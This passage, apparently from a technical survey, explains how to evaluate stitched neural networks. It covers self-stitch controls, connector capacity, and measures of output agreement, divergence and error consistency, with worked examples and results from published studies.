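$Q$ depends on the test images, so a smooth curve does not prove compatibility. For the sender that relied on a coloured pixel, $Q$ is low on ordinary images. On images that contain the pixel, that sender and the ordinary receiver should both be right most of the time, so $Q$ is high even though they use different cues. $Q$ is not meaningful if the sender and the receiver were trained on different classes.

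A second training run of the receiver, with a new random initialisation, is a more demanding comparison. Stitching it into the first run shows how much agreement is normal for networks that share a design, a dataset and a training procedure. A pair that scores 85% looks poor beside an identity stitch at 100%, but ordinary if two runs of the same network also score 85%. Athanasiadis and colleagues used such a pair as an intermediate case between the identity stitch and senders with a different training objective or cue. In the deep layers, standard stitching gave high agreement for all of them, so matching the second-run reference is not sufficient either. An untrained sender is still a useful extra control.

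### What a self-stitch rules out

Mai and colleagues used self-stitches to separate the sender's contribution from the connector's adaptation to fMoW. They gave each parent network the same kind of connector, at the same position, with the same two-stage training.

| Sender → receiver | Cut after layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → DINOv2 | 59.7% | 68.2% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP2 → SigLIP2 | 62.0% | 69.4% | 68.9% |
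| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | 68.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | 69.6% | 70.4% | 72.2% |

Without a connector, a linear classifier scored 46.7% on DINOv2's features and 53.5% on SigLIP2's. Adding a connector at layer 22 inside DINOv2 alone raised accuracy by 23.2 points, to 69.9%. Replacing DINOv2's early layers with SigLIP2's added only another 2.3 points, for a total of 72.2%. Comparing that 72.2% with DINOv2's original 46.7% would attribute the whole gain to SigLIP2, when almost all of it came from the connector.

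The remaining gains are small but probably real. The two stitched networks beat the better self-stitch by 1.9 and 2.3 points, or about 31 and 37 of the 1,612 test images. Each gain is a little over two standard errors, counting only the images that one of the two compared networks gets right and the other gets wrong. The stitched networks also did better in most comparisons on two other classification datasets, with a few exceptions. On aircraft images, for example, SigLIP2 into DINOv2 at layer 22 scored 91.0%, just below DINOv2's self-stitch at 91.2%.

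Comparing with the self-stitch can also reveal a weak sender. CLIP, an older model trained on images and captions, scored 64.0% on fMoW as a sender into DINOv2 at layer 22, compared with 69.9% for DINOv2's self-stitch. The reverse stitch, DINOv2 into CLIP, scored 71.9%, well above both self-stitches.

The self-stitch is a less reliable reference at early cuts. After layer 6, DINOv2 stitched to itself scored 41.5%, below the 46.7% it reached with no connector. A connector that changed nothing would have done better, so training evidently failed to find a good solution. Beating a self-stitch is informative only if the self-stitch scores at least as well as the plain network.

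The control rules out an extra trainable module, or adaptation to satellite images, as the explanation for the whole gain. It does not establish that the connector translated the sender's representation into the receiver's. Mai and colleagues note that if the connector reproduced the receiver's features perfectly, the stitched network should only match the receiver's self-stitch. A score above that level is, if anything, evidence against faithful translation.

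### How much the connector can do

Mai and colleagues used a small two-layer network with a nonlinearity between the layers, which has more capacity than the usual affine connector. For DINOv2 into SigLIP2 with a cut after layer 2, it scored 51.7% and a linear connector scored 26.1%, so the same pair can look moderately or barely compatible depending on the connector. With a cut after layer 22, the scores were much closer, at 71.8% for the two-layer network and 69.6% for the linear connector. A third type, which adapted a whole transformer layer and could move information between tokens, scored only 67.3% there, so extra flexibility doesn't guarantee a better result. Self-stitches need the same connector as the stitch they are compared with, because otherwise the difference in connector capacity also affects the comparison.

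The opposite extreme is to use no connector, which leaves no room for compensation. This fails badly for independently trained networks. Csiszárik and colleagues measured an average cross-entropy of 4.69 between the receiver and a ResNet-20 stitched this way, whereas giving all ten classes equal probability would score about 2.30. But reordering the neurons of one network is enough to cause this failure, so it is not evidence that the networks are incompatible.

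Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, found pairs for which it works. They trained one network briefly, made two copies, and trained the copies separately with different data order and augmentation. The copies satisfied a property called layerwise linear feature connectivity. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are their weights and $f^{(\ell)}(\theta)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ of a network with weights $\theta$, then for every mixing proportion $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

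$$c\,f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) \approx \alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha) f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B)$$

for some positive number $c$, usually close to 1. In words, averaging the weights has about the same effect as averaging the activations.

Zhou and colleagues then joined the early layers of one copy directly to the late layers of the other. For VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, the originals had error rates of 6.87% and 7.1%, and the stitched versions ranged from 6.88% to 11.84%. For ResNet-20, the originals had error rates of about 8.6%, and the stitched versions ranged from 8.99% to 13.35%. This is strong evidence of compatibility, because there was no trained connector that could have produced the right answers in some other way. But it covers only networks with shared early training, since the two copies of each network had the first 5 of 160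 epochs in common.

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, give a formal account of what a linear connector can and cannot reveal. They define the excess stitching risk as

$$\min_{T}\,\mathcal{R}(g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\leq i}) \;-\; \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}_g}\mathcal{R}(h'),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the expected squared error and $\mathcal{H}_g$ is the set of models of the receiver's type. It resembles the stitching penalty, but the baseline is the best model of that type instead of the particular receiver at hand.

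One of their results concerns cuts just before the final classifier. If the rest of the receiver is a single matrix $W$ and the connector is a matrix $S$, the stitched output is $WS f_{\leq i}(x)$. If $W$ can produce every combination of class scores, $WS$ can equal any matrix of the right size. The best stitched network is then the best linear classifier on the sender's features, and the receiver's weights don't affect the score. High accuracy at the last cut is therefore not evidence about whether the two networks are compatible.

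For earlier cuts, Insulla and colleagues derive an upper bound. Let $\tilde{A}$ be the mean squared error that remains after the best linear direct matching, $R_g$ the receiver's risk, and $\kappa$ the largest factor by which the receiver's late layers can magnify a difference in their input. Then

$$\min_T \mathcal{R}(g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\leq i}) \;\leq\; R_g + \kappa^2\tilde{A} + 2\kappa\sqrt{\tilde{A}\,R_g}.$$

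With $R_g = 0.04$, $\tilde{A} = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 1$, the stitched risk is at most 0.09. With $\kappa = 10$, the bound is 1.44, which is higher than the risk of 1 from predicting zero for every class. A small matching error is therefore reassuring only if the later layers don't magnify it, which fits what Mai and colleagues saw at early cuts. Close representations guarantee a good stitch when $\kappa$ is moderate, but the converse doesn't hold.

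## Measuring agreement with the receiver's original outputs

Accuracy compares the stitched network with the labels. Agreement compares it with the receiver, by counting the test inputs on which both predict the same class:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_c h(x_i)_c = \arg\max_c g(x_i)_c\Big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two predicted classes match and 0 if they don't. The formula doesn't use labels, so a researcher can also measure agreement on unlabelled images. The main difficulty is that agreement rises with accuracy.

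### What the two accuracies already determine

Suppose the receiver is right on a share $a$ of the inputs and the stitched network on a share $b$. If $a + b$ is more than 1, the two sets of correct answers must overlap on at least $a + b - 1$ of the inputs, and there both networks predict the true class. This gives a minimum for agreement. The maximum comes from the difference between the accuracies. The more accurate network is right on at least $|a-b|$ of the inputs that the other gets wrong, and the two cannot agree on those. Therefore

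$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1) \;\leq\; \text{agreement} \;\leq\; 1 - |a - b|.$$

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, show how accuracy can affect agreement, using three independent models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The second model therefore looks closer to the third than the first does, although nobody trained either to resemble the other. Similarly, when a researcher ranks several senders by agreement with one receiver, the ranking may largely repeat the ranking by accuracy.

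Within the bounds, agreement does add information. Take a receiver and a stitched network that are both 95% accurate on 10,000 test images in ten classes, with these invented counts:

| | Stitched network right | Stitched network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Receiver right** | 9,300 | 200 |
| **Receiver wrong** | 200 | 300, of which 240 have the same wrong class |

The networks agree on the 9,300 images that both get right and on the 240 that both put in the same wrong class. That makes 9,540 images, or 95.4%. Based on the accuracies alone, agreement could have been anywhere from 90% to 100%.

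If the two networks made their errors independently and spread them evenly over the nine wrong classes, both would be right on $0.95 \times 0.95 = 90.25\%$ of images. Both would be wrong on 0.25%, and one in nine of those would match by chance, adding about 0.03 points. The expected agreement would be about 90.3%, about five points below the observed 95.4%.

Agreement on the receiver's 500 mistakes is more informative. The stitched network gives the same wrong answer as the receiver on 240 of them, or 48%. If the two networks made errors independently, they would match on about three.

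### Correcting for chance

A standard correction rescales agreement so that 0 means "no more than chance" and 1 means perfect agreement:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}.$$

For the invented example this is $(0.954 - 0.903)/(1 - 0.903) \approx 0.53$, so the pair's agreement is about halfway between the level expected from independent errors and that of identical predictions.

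Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend the correction to probabilities. They developed their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), to compare language models on multiple-choice questions, and they also give a version for classification. It starts from the overlap of the two probability vectors:

$$\text{observed} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c} g(x_i)_c\, h(x_i)_c.$$

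If each network drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, this is how often the two answers would match. The expected value assumes that each network always gives the correct class its average probability, $\bar g$ or $\bar h$, and divides the rest evenly among the other $C-1$ classes:

$$\text{expected} = \bar g\,\bar h + \frac{(1-\bar g)(1-\bar h)}{C-1}.$$

If both models put all their probability on the class they predict, $\bar g$ and $\bar h$ equal the two models' accuracies, and CAPA gives the same 0.53 for the invented example.

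Goel and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two classes. One model outputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), and the other outputs (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4). The right answer is the first class for the first input and the second class for the second. Both models choose the first class each time, so their agreement is 100%. The overlap is 0.61 and the expected value is 0.505, which gives a CAPA of 0.21. CAPA is lower than the agreement because the second model is much less sure of the answers they share.

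But CAPA has a serious drawback for stitching. The ideal stitched network is an exact copy of the receiver, and an exact copy scores 1 only if the receiver is certain of its answers. Suppose the receiver always gives probability 0.7 to the right class and 0.2 and 0.1 to the other two. A perfect copy has an overlap of $0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54$. The expected value is $0.49 + 0.09/2 = 0.535$, so the perfect copy's CAPA is about 0.01. This follows from the definition, and Goel and colleagues show that CAPA stays below 1 and approaches it as the models become confident. For an unsure receiver, the stitched network's score should be compared with the receiver's CAPA with itself.

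The chance baseline is also too low, which inflates the corrected score. Its assumption that errors are evenly spread has little effect in the invented example. Even if two networks that were both wrong always chose the same wrong class, expected agreement would rise only from 90.3% to 90.5%. The assumption of independence matters more, because unrelated networks tend to fail on the same blurred, mislabelled or ambiguous images. A corrected score well above 0 is therefore normal for any two competent networks.

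Stanton and colleagues address this with a control that works better than a formula. They study distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). They also train a second student in the same way from a different, independently trained teacher. If both students agree equally well with the first teacher, the agreement comes from general competence rather than anything specific to that teacher.

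The same control would work for stitching. A researcher could train the receiver a second time, stitch the same sender into that second receiver, and measure how well the result agrees with the *first* receiver. In the original stitched network, only agreement above that level is specific to the first receiver.

### Equal accuracy without matching predictions

Distillation is also the best-documented example of networks that match in accuracy but differ in their predictions. It resembles soft-label fitting, except that all the student's weights are trainable. When the student has the same architecture as the teacher, it could in principle copy the teacher exactly.

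On an easy task, a distilled student can nearly match its teacher's outputs. Stanton and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 200 MNIST digits and distilled it into a network of the same design. With enough additional images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images. They then tried a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With less distillation data, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As the researchers added synthetic images, the student's accuracy fell toward the teacher's and agreement rose, but agreement stayed below 80% even with the largest set.

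Results for a smaller ResNet-20 show that accuracy, agreement and internal similarity can differ considerably. The teachers were 70.5% accurate on average, and the students agreed with them on 77.2% of test images. If a student of the same accuracy made errors independently of its teacher, they would agree on about 50%, so the students had clearly learned something from their teachers. They still predicted a different class for almost a quarter of the images. Yet CKA, which measures the geometric similarity of two sets of activations, was 0.94, 0.93 and 0.89 at the three stages of the network, so high CKA doesn't guarantee matching predictions.

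The students had enough capacity to match their teachers, and Stanton and colleagues traced much of the mismatch to optimisation. After 300 passes through the data, a ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the *training* images, and 5,000 passes raised this to 83%. A student that started with its weights 37.5% of the way from random values to the teacher's reached nearly 100% agreement. Stitching trains far fewer weights, but the connector's training signal also passes through nonlinear layers, so an identity stitch remains a useful check when agreement is low.

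Later distillation studies differ on how closely the two scores are related. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong positive correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and the improvement from distillation, although agreement always fell short of 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested language models on reasoning tasks and found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and performance, and a negative one on two sets of arithmetic problems. The relationship seems to depend on the setting, so researchers have to measure agreement rather than infer it from accuracy.

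### Comparing whole distributions

Comparing only predicted classes ignores most of what a classifier outputs. Goel and colleagues point out that two models with outputs (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) count as disagreeing, although their outputs are almost identical. Models with outputs (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) count as agreeing, even though the first is nearly certain and the second is nearly guessing. Several measures compare the full probability vectors instead.

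The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the receiver to the stitched network is

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\Vert\,h) = \sum_c g_c \log\frac{g_c}{h_c}.$$

The KL divergence is 0 if the vectors are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The order matters because the first vector supplies the weights. $\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert h)$ becomes large when the stitched network gives almost no probability to a class that has appreciable probability under the receiver, and $\mathrm{KL}(h\Vert g)$ becomes large when the roles are reversed. The first order suits a test of whether stitching preserves the receiver's behaviour, and Stanton and colleagues use the equivalent order, from teacher to student. Soft-label fitting minimises this same quantity, so it is weak evidence after such fitting.

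Cross-entropy to the receiver, $-\sum_c g_c \log h_c$, equals $\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert h)$ plus the receiver's own entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. Csiszárik and colleagues report this cross-entropy alongside relative accuracy. For a fixed receiver and test set, it ranks connectors exactly as the KL divergence does, but its value for a perfect copy is the receiver's entropy, not 0. Its scale also depends on the task, so a lower value on a different task is not evidence that the networks are more compatible. For example, stitching without a connector gave 4.69 for ResNet-20 but only 0.36 for Inception V1 on a face dataset with 40 labels.

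The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats both networks alike by comparing each with their average, $m = (g+h)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(g,h) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(g\,\Vert\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(h\,\Vert\,m).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, so a few extreme inputs cannot dominate the average. Goel and colleagues considered using it for their own measure but decided against it, partly because it falls as the models become more accurate. They describe correcting it for chance, while keeping its useful mathematical properties, as an open problem.

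Athanasiadis and colleagues use agreement probability, which adapts the overlap from CAPA:

$$\text{agreement probability} = \frac{g \cdot h}{\max(g \cdot g,\; h \cdot h)}, \qquad g \cdot h = \sum_c g_c h_c.$$

The denominator is meant to keep confident predictions from dominating the average over the test set. It also gives a perfect copy ($g = h$) a score of exactly 1, however unsure the receiver is. The score is 0 if the two vectors share no class. When both networks put all their probability on one class, the score reduces to ordinary agreement. Unlike CAPA, it has no correction for chance.

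For example, suppose the receiver outputs $g = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and the stitched network outputs $h = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05)$. Both predict the first class. The overlap is $0.63 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.645$, and the larger of the two self-overlaps is $h \cdot h = 0.815$, so the agreement probability is $0.645/0.815 \approx 0.79$.

| Measure | This example | A perfect copy of $g$ | Worst possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
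| Same predicted class | yes | yes | no |
| Agreement probability | 0.79 | 1 | 0 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert h)$ | 0.17 nats | 0 | no limit |
| $\mathrm{KL}(h\Vert g)$ | 0.12 nats | 0 | no limit |
| Cross-entropy to the receiver | 0.97 nats | 0.80 | no limit |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.035 nats | 0 | 0.69 |

Agreement probability ranks Goel and colleagues' two pairs in the opposite order from ordinary agreement. It is 0.999 for the nearly identical pair and 0.52 for the pair with the same predicted class but very different confidence.

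KL divergence can also be used to choose where to join two networks before any connector exists, as in *KLAS* (Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues, 2026). The method attaches a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, to each block of both networks and compares the probes' outputs. This is a practical way to find promising places to join them. In one test, it recovered 88.9% of the joints in a combination that had given a good balance of accuracy and computation, compared with 33.3% for direct matching. But the comparison does not show whether a finished stitched network behaves like its receiver, because the probes only measure how well each block predicts the labels.

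### How confidence affects each measure

A stitched network can rank the classes as the receiver does but be more or less confident. Classifiers compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and convert the logits to probabilities with the softmax function. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number can change the confidence but not the order of the classes. In the next table, the receiver's output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the stitched network's output comes from scaling the receiver's logits in this way.

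| Logits multiplied by | Resulting $h$ | Same class | $\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert h)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(h\Vert g)$ | Jensen-Shannon | Agreement probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.52, 0.28, 0.20) | yes | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.018 | 0.82 |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.91, 0.07, 0.02) | yes | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.037 | 0.79 |
| 4 | (0.99, 0.01, 0.00) | yes | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.103 | 0.71 |

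Cross-entropy to the receiver is always 0.80 above the first KL column. As the multiplier grows further, $\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert h)$ increases without limit, but $\mathrm{KL}(h\Vert g)$ never exceeds 0.36 and agreement probability never falls below 0.70. So a large $\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert h)$ may come from overconfidence alone. This is a realistic concern after hard-label fitting, which rewards the stitched network for pushing the probability of the true class towards 1.

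Rescaling the stitched network's logits shows how much of a divergence comes from confidence. In the worked example, the best rescaling turns $h$ from (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) into (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), and $\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert h)$ falls from 0.17 to 0.017, so about nine tenths of the divergence was due to confidence. The rest reflects a real difference, because the receiver gives the second class a higher probability than the third, while the stitched network gives them equal probabilities. In practice, a researcher would fit one multiplier for all inputs on held-out data, then report the divergence before and after rescaling.

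The measures also differ in how they treat unlikely classes. Suppose a receiver sees a handwritten 4 and assigns a probability of 0.99 to "4" and the remaining 0.01 to "9", which has a similar shape. A stitched network also assigns 0.99 to "4", but puts nearly all the rest on "7" and only 0.0001 on "9". The agreement probability is 0.9999, which would normally count as a perfect match, while $\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert h)$ is 0.05 nats, which is small but clearly nonzero. If the runner-up classes reveal which cue a network uses, the KL divergence is more likely to detect the difference.

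### Next-token predictions in language models

For a language model, the classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and the model outputs a probability for each token coming next. The stitched model ends with the receiver's output layer, so the stitched model and the receiver always have the same vocabulary. A researcher can therefore compute $\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert h)$ at every position in a text and average the results.

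The main published results on stitched language models use a different score. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025), which uses affine maps between residual streams, reports cross-entropy on the actual next token in web text. This is the language-model counterpart of accuracy, since it compares the stitched model's predictions with the text rather than with the receiver's original outputs.

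| Sender → receiver | Sender alone | Receiver alone | Stitched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → Pythia 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small → GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| GPT-2 medium → GPT-2 small | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B → Gemma 2 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B → Gemma 2 2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 |

The GPT-2 small-to-medium stitch has a loss 0.31 nats higher (worse) than its receiver's, so it gives the actual next token about 73% as much probability, as a geometric average. This gap differs from a KL divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for every possible token and weights each token by the receiver's probability. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that appears in the text, so two models could have the same loss and still spread their probability over very different alternatives.

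The stitched model's 3.08 is also almost identical to the sender's 3.07. The stitched model may predict much as GPT-2 small does, even though its final layers come from GPT-2 medium, or it may differ from both models. Measuring its average KL divergence to the sender and to the receiver would help settle this. The results would be fairly strong evidence, because Chen and colleagues fitted their maps to activations, not to output probabilities.

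### The verdict on the known cases

Smith and colleagues report accuracies for their controlled cases, but not agreement. Using the bounds, we can derive much of what we would have learned from measuring agreement, sometimes almost exactly.

In case (a), a colour sender is stitched to a digit receiver. Smith and colleagues designed the training sets so that the networks would exceed 98% accuracy on images in which colour and digit always match. Two networks this accurate must agree on more than 96% of those images, even if one uses only colour and the other only shape. The digit receiver averaged 97.8% accuracy and the best colour stitches averaged 99.9%, so these stitched networks must agree with the receiver on 97.7% to 97.9% of images.

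Agreement cannot reliably separate a sender that uses the wrong cue from one with an identical representation. A perfect translation would give 100%, about two points above the colour sender's agreement, but even the digit network stitched to itself falls short of that. It reached 99.5% accuracy, so its agreement with the original lies between 97.3% and 98.3%, a range that contains all of the colour sender's.

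Looking only at the receiver's mistakes doesn't help much here. The receiver gets about 220 in every 10,000 images wrong, while the colour stitch gets about 10 wrong and the self-stitch about 50, so neither can repeat more than a small part of the receiver's mistakes. In both cases, the connector has learned to correct most of them.

**Case (b), plain colour patches.** The stitched network is 100% accurate, so its predictions are the colour labels, and its agreement with the receiver equals the receiver's own accuracy on those labels. Smith and colleagues do not report that accuracy, but it should be about 10%, because training on greyscale digits provides no basis for associating particular colours with particular digits. The exact figure depends on which digits the receiver predicts for blank patches. Measuring agreement would correctly reject this stitch, but the comparison is somewhat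 artificial because the receiver's predictions for images without digits were never meaningful.

**Case (c), clustered noise.** Without images there is no original receiver output, so agreement and all the divergence measures are undefined.

**Case (d), one network with shifted labels.** The receiver predicts the true digit on about 99% of MNIST images, and the best stitched networks predict the next digit up on about 99%. They can agree only on images where the receiver doesn't predict the true digit or the stitched network doesn't predict the next one, which is at most 2% of images. For the two networks with 100% accuracy, agreement is exactly 0.

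Here low agreement correctly counts against the connector but wrongly suggests that the two representations differ, when they are identical. Klabunde and colleagues note that output-based measures assume that each output column refers to the same class in both networks, and the shifted labels break this assumption. Shifting the stitched network's predictions back by one would restore agreement to at least 98%. The problem also depends on hard-label fitting. Soft-label fitting and direct matching do not use the hard labels, so the shift would not affect them.

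| Case | Known answer | Agreement with the receiver (derived) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Colour sender, digit receiver | different cues | 97.7–97.9% | misses the difference |
| (b) Colour patches, digit receiver | compensation | probably near 10% | detects it |
| (c) Noise, digit or ImageNet receiver | compensation | undefined | no verdict |
| (d) Same network, shifted labels | identical representations, compensating connector | at most 2% | detects the compensation but not the identity |

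Case (a) is the most important failure because it most closely resembles ordinary practice. Smith and Marcu (2024), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, had already made the general objection that two models can make the same predictions and still represent very different information. High agreement on one set of images therefore does not establish compatibility. Low agreement is more informative because the shared late layers cannot cause it, although poor fitting may.

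Measurements by Athanasiadis and colleagues support the derived verdict on case (a). Their pixel-reliant sender's high scores in the deep layers were agreement probabilities, so replacing predicted classes with full probabilities did not solve the problem. Direct matching did better at earlier cuts, where agreement for this sender dropped in many of their experiments. Agreement recovered only in the deeper layers of convolutional networks, or at the last layer of vision transformers. But direct matching generally gave the lowest agreement for other pairs as well, so a drop is convincing only if a second training run of the receiver, stitched the same way at the same cut, does not also show it.

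## Comparing which inputs the networks get wrong

Agreement did not expose the colour sender because nearly all the matching predictions were correct, and a correct answer does not show which cue produced it. Shared mistakes are more informative because there are nine ways to misclassify a digit and only one way to get it right. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, compare this with a multiple-choice exam, where correct answers reveal little about how students reasoned, but two students who keep choosing the same wrong options may share a misunderstanding. They may also choose the same wrong option because the question is ambiguous.

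### Error consistency

Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency to measure whether two classifiers fail on the same inputs. It counts each answer only as right or wrong and ignores which wrong class a network chose. The observed overlap is the share of inputs on which both networks are right or both are wrong:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{n_{\text{both right}} + n_{\text{both wrong}}}{n}.$$

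If the networks have accuracies $a$ and $b$ and make their mistakes independently, the expected overlap is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

Error consistency then applies the same correction for chance as corrected agreement, known as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The value of $\kappa$ is 1 when the networks fail on exactly the same inputs and 0 when their mistakes are independent. In the invented example of 10,000 images, the receiver and the stitched network are each 95% accurate, and they are both right on 9,300 images and both wrong on 300. The observed overlap is 0.96 and the expected overlap is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, so $\kappa = 0.055/0.095 \approx 0.58$.

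*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) explains $\kappa$ with a model in which one classifier copies the other's right-or-wrong result on some share of the inputs and otherwise makes mistakes at random. If the two accuracies are equal, $\kappa$ is the copied share, here 58%. The same figure is the difference between the stitched network's error rate on images the receiver gets wrong (60%) and its error rate on images the receiver gets right (2.1%).

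A $\kappa$ of 0.58 is not especially high. Among the ImageNet networks that Geirhos and colleagues compared, the highest value was 0.793, between a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-18, which differ in depth and layer connections and had not been stitched together. A stitched network's $\kappa$ should therefore be compared with a reference, such as the $\kappa$ between the whole sender and the whole receiver. Geirhos and colleagues also regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, always return the same sorted list but use different steps.

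The measure is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for $\kappa$ was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs. In the invented example, the margin of error would be roughly ±0.04 with 10,000 images and ±0.12 with 1,000. Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means resampling the inputs with replacement many times and recalculating $\kappa$ each time.

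### When the accuracies differ

$\kappa$ can be high only if the two accuracies are similar. If one network makes no mistakes and the other makes some, $\kappa$ is 0 however many the other makes. If neither makes any, $\kappa$ is undefined. This is a serious limitation for the controlled cases of Smith and colleagues, because their stitched networks are nearly perfect on the labels used to fit the connector. The reported accuracies determine most of the answer:

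| Case | Receiver's accuracy | Stitched network's accuracy | Possible $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Colour sender, digit receiver | 97.8% | 99.9% | about 0 to 0.09 |
| Digit network stitched to itself, same images | 97.8% | 99.5% | −0.01 to 0.37 |
| (b) Colour patches, digit receiver | probably near 10% | 100% | 0 |
| (d) Colour-Only network, shifted labels, scored on the original ones | 100% | 0% | 0 |

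The digit network stitched to itself cannot score above 0.37, even though its two representations are identical. The colour sender also scores low, which looks correct, but both scores are low mainly because the connector corrected most of the receiver's mistakes. Case (c) again yields no result because it has no images.

Klein and colleagues recommend choosing inputs on which the reference network is right half the time. Under their copying model, $\kappa$ then equals the copied share whatever the other network's accuracy. A researcher could reach that balance by pairing all of the receiver's mistakes with an equal number of its correct answers, but using harder images would also provide more mistakes to study. The images should still be recognisable, because *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) found that even people's errors had much less in common with each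 other under the most extreme distortions, where people's accuracy fell to chance.

### Which wrong class

Error consistency counts two networks as agreeing when one mistakes a bear for a cat and the other mistakes it for a book. Xu and colleagues therefore propose misclassification agreement, which considers only the inputs that both networks get wrong. It is the share of these inputs that both networks assign to the same wrong class, corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa. In the invented example, the networks choose the same wrong class for 240 of the 300 joint errors, or 80%. If both networks spread their wrong answers evenly over the ten classes, they would agree by chance on 10%, and misclassification agreement would be $(0.8-0.1)/(1-0.1) \approx 0.78$.

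That correction is too small if most networks make the same mistake on an image, such as calling a particular cat a dog. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline for language models. For each question, it uses the other models to estimate how often two models would choose the same wrong answer. This approach would suit stitching, but it requires several extra networks.

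Some evidence suggests that knowing which wrong class a network predicts adds information. Xu and colleagues compared pretrained networks on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs. The activations of Inception, an older convolutional network, differed clearly from those of other convolutional networks. Misclassification agreement also separated many of the pairs that included Inception from the rest, while error consistency separated them less well. These networks were not stitched, however, and a fitted connector could weaken the link between similar activations and similar mistakes.

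A confusion table counts a network's mistakes by class, with a row for each true class and a column for each wrong prediction. Two networks can have identical tables without sharing a single mistake, for instance if each labels 40 cats as dogs but the cats are different. Xu and colleagues turn each row into a probability distribution, measure the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two networks' corresponding rows, and sum the results, weighted by the number of errors. If the total is $D$, their class-level error similarity is $1/(1+D)$. Because the weights are raw counts, scores are comparable only if the numbers of errors are similar.

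The confusion table is particularly useful for case (d). Scored against the original labels, the stitched MNIST network classifies almost every 7 as an 8 and almost every 8 as a 9. The receiver makes few mistakes and has no such pattern. $\kappa$ is close to 0 because one network is almost always right and the other almost always wrong, but the table shows how the connector has changed the predictions.

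### Comparing all three networks

If the stitched network makes a mistake that the receiver does not, the mistake may come from the sender. A three-way comparison therefore runs the sender, the receiver and the stitched network on the same inputs, focusing on those where the sender and receiver disagree.

| Sender | Receiver | Stitched network | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | the receiver's wrong class | the late layers treat the sender's representation much like their own |
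| right | wrong | right | better information from the sender, or a connector that learned the task |
| wrong | right | the sender's wrong class | the sender's early layers lost the information |
| wrong | right | right | the information survived in the sender's early layers |
| either right or wrong | either right or wrong | a wrong class that neither parent chose | compensation or poor fitting |

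A mistake inherited from the sender isn't evidence of a bad connector, since no connector can recover information that the sender discarded. Mai and colleagues suggest this explanation for CLIP's poor results as a sender. But the sender's own mistake may have arisen in its late layers, which the stitched network does not contain. Training a linear classifier on the sender's activations at the joining layer can help check this. If the classifier gets the image right, the information was still available at that layer. A wrong answer is less conclusive, especially at an early layer, where the information may be present but not linearly separable.

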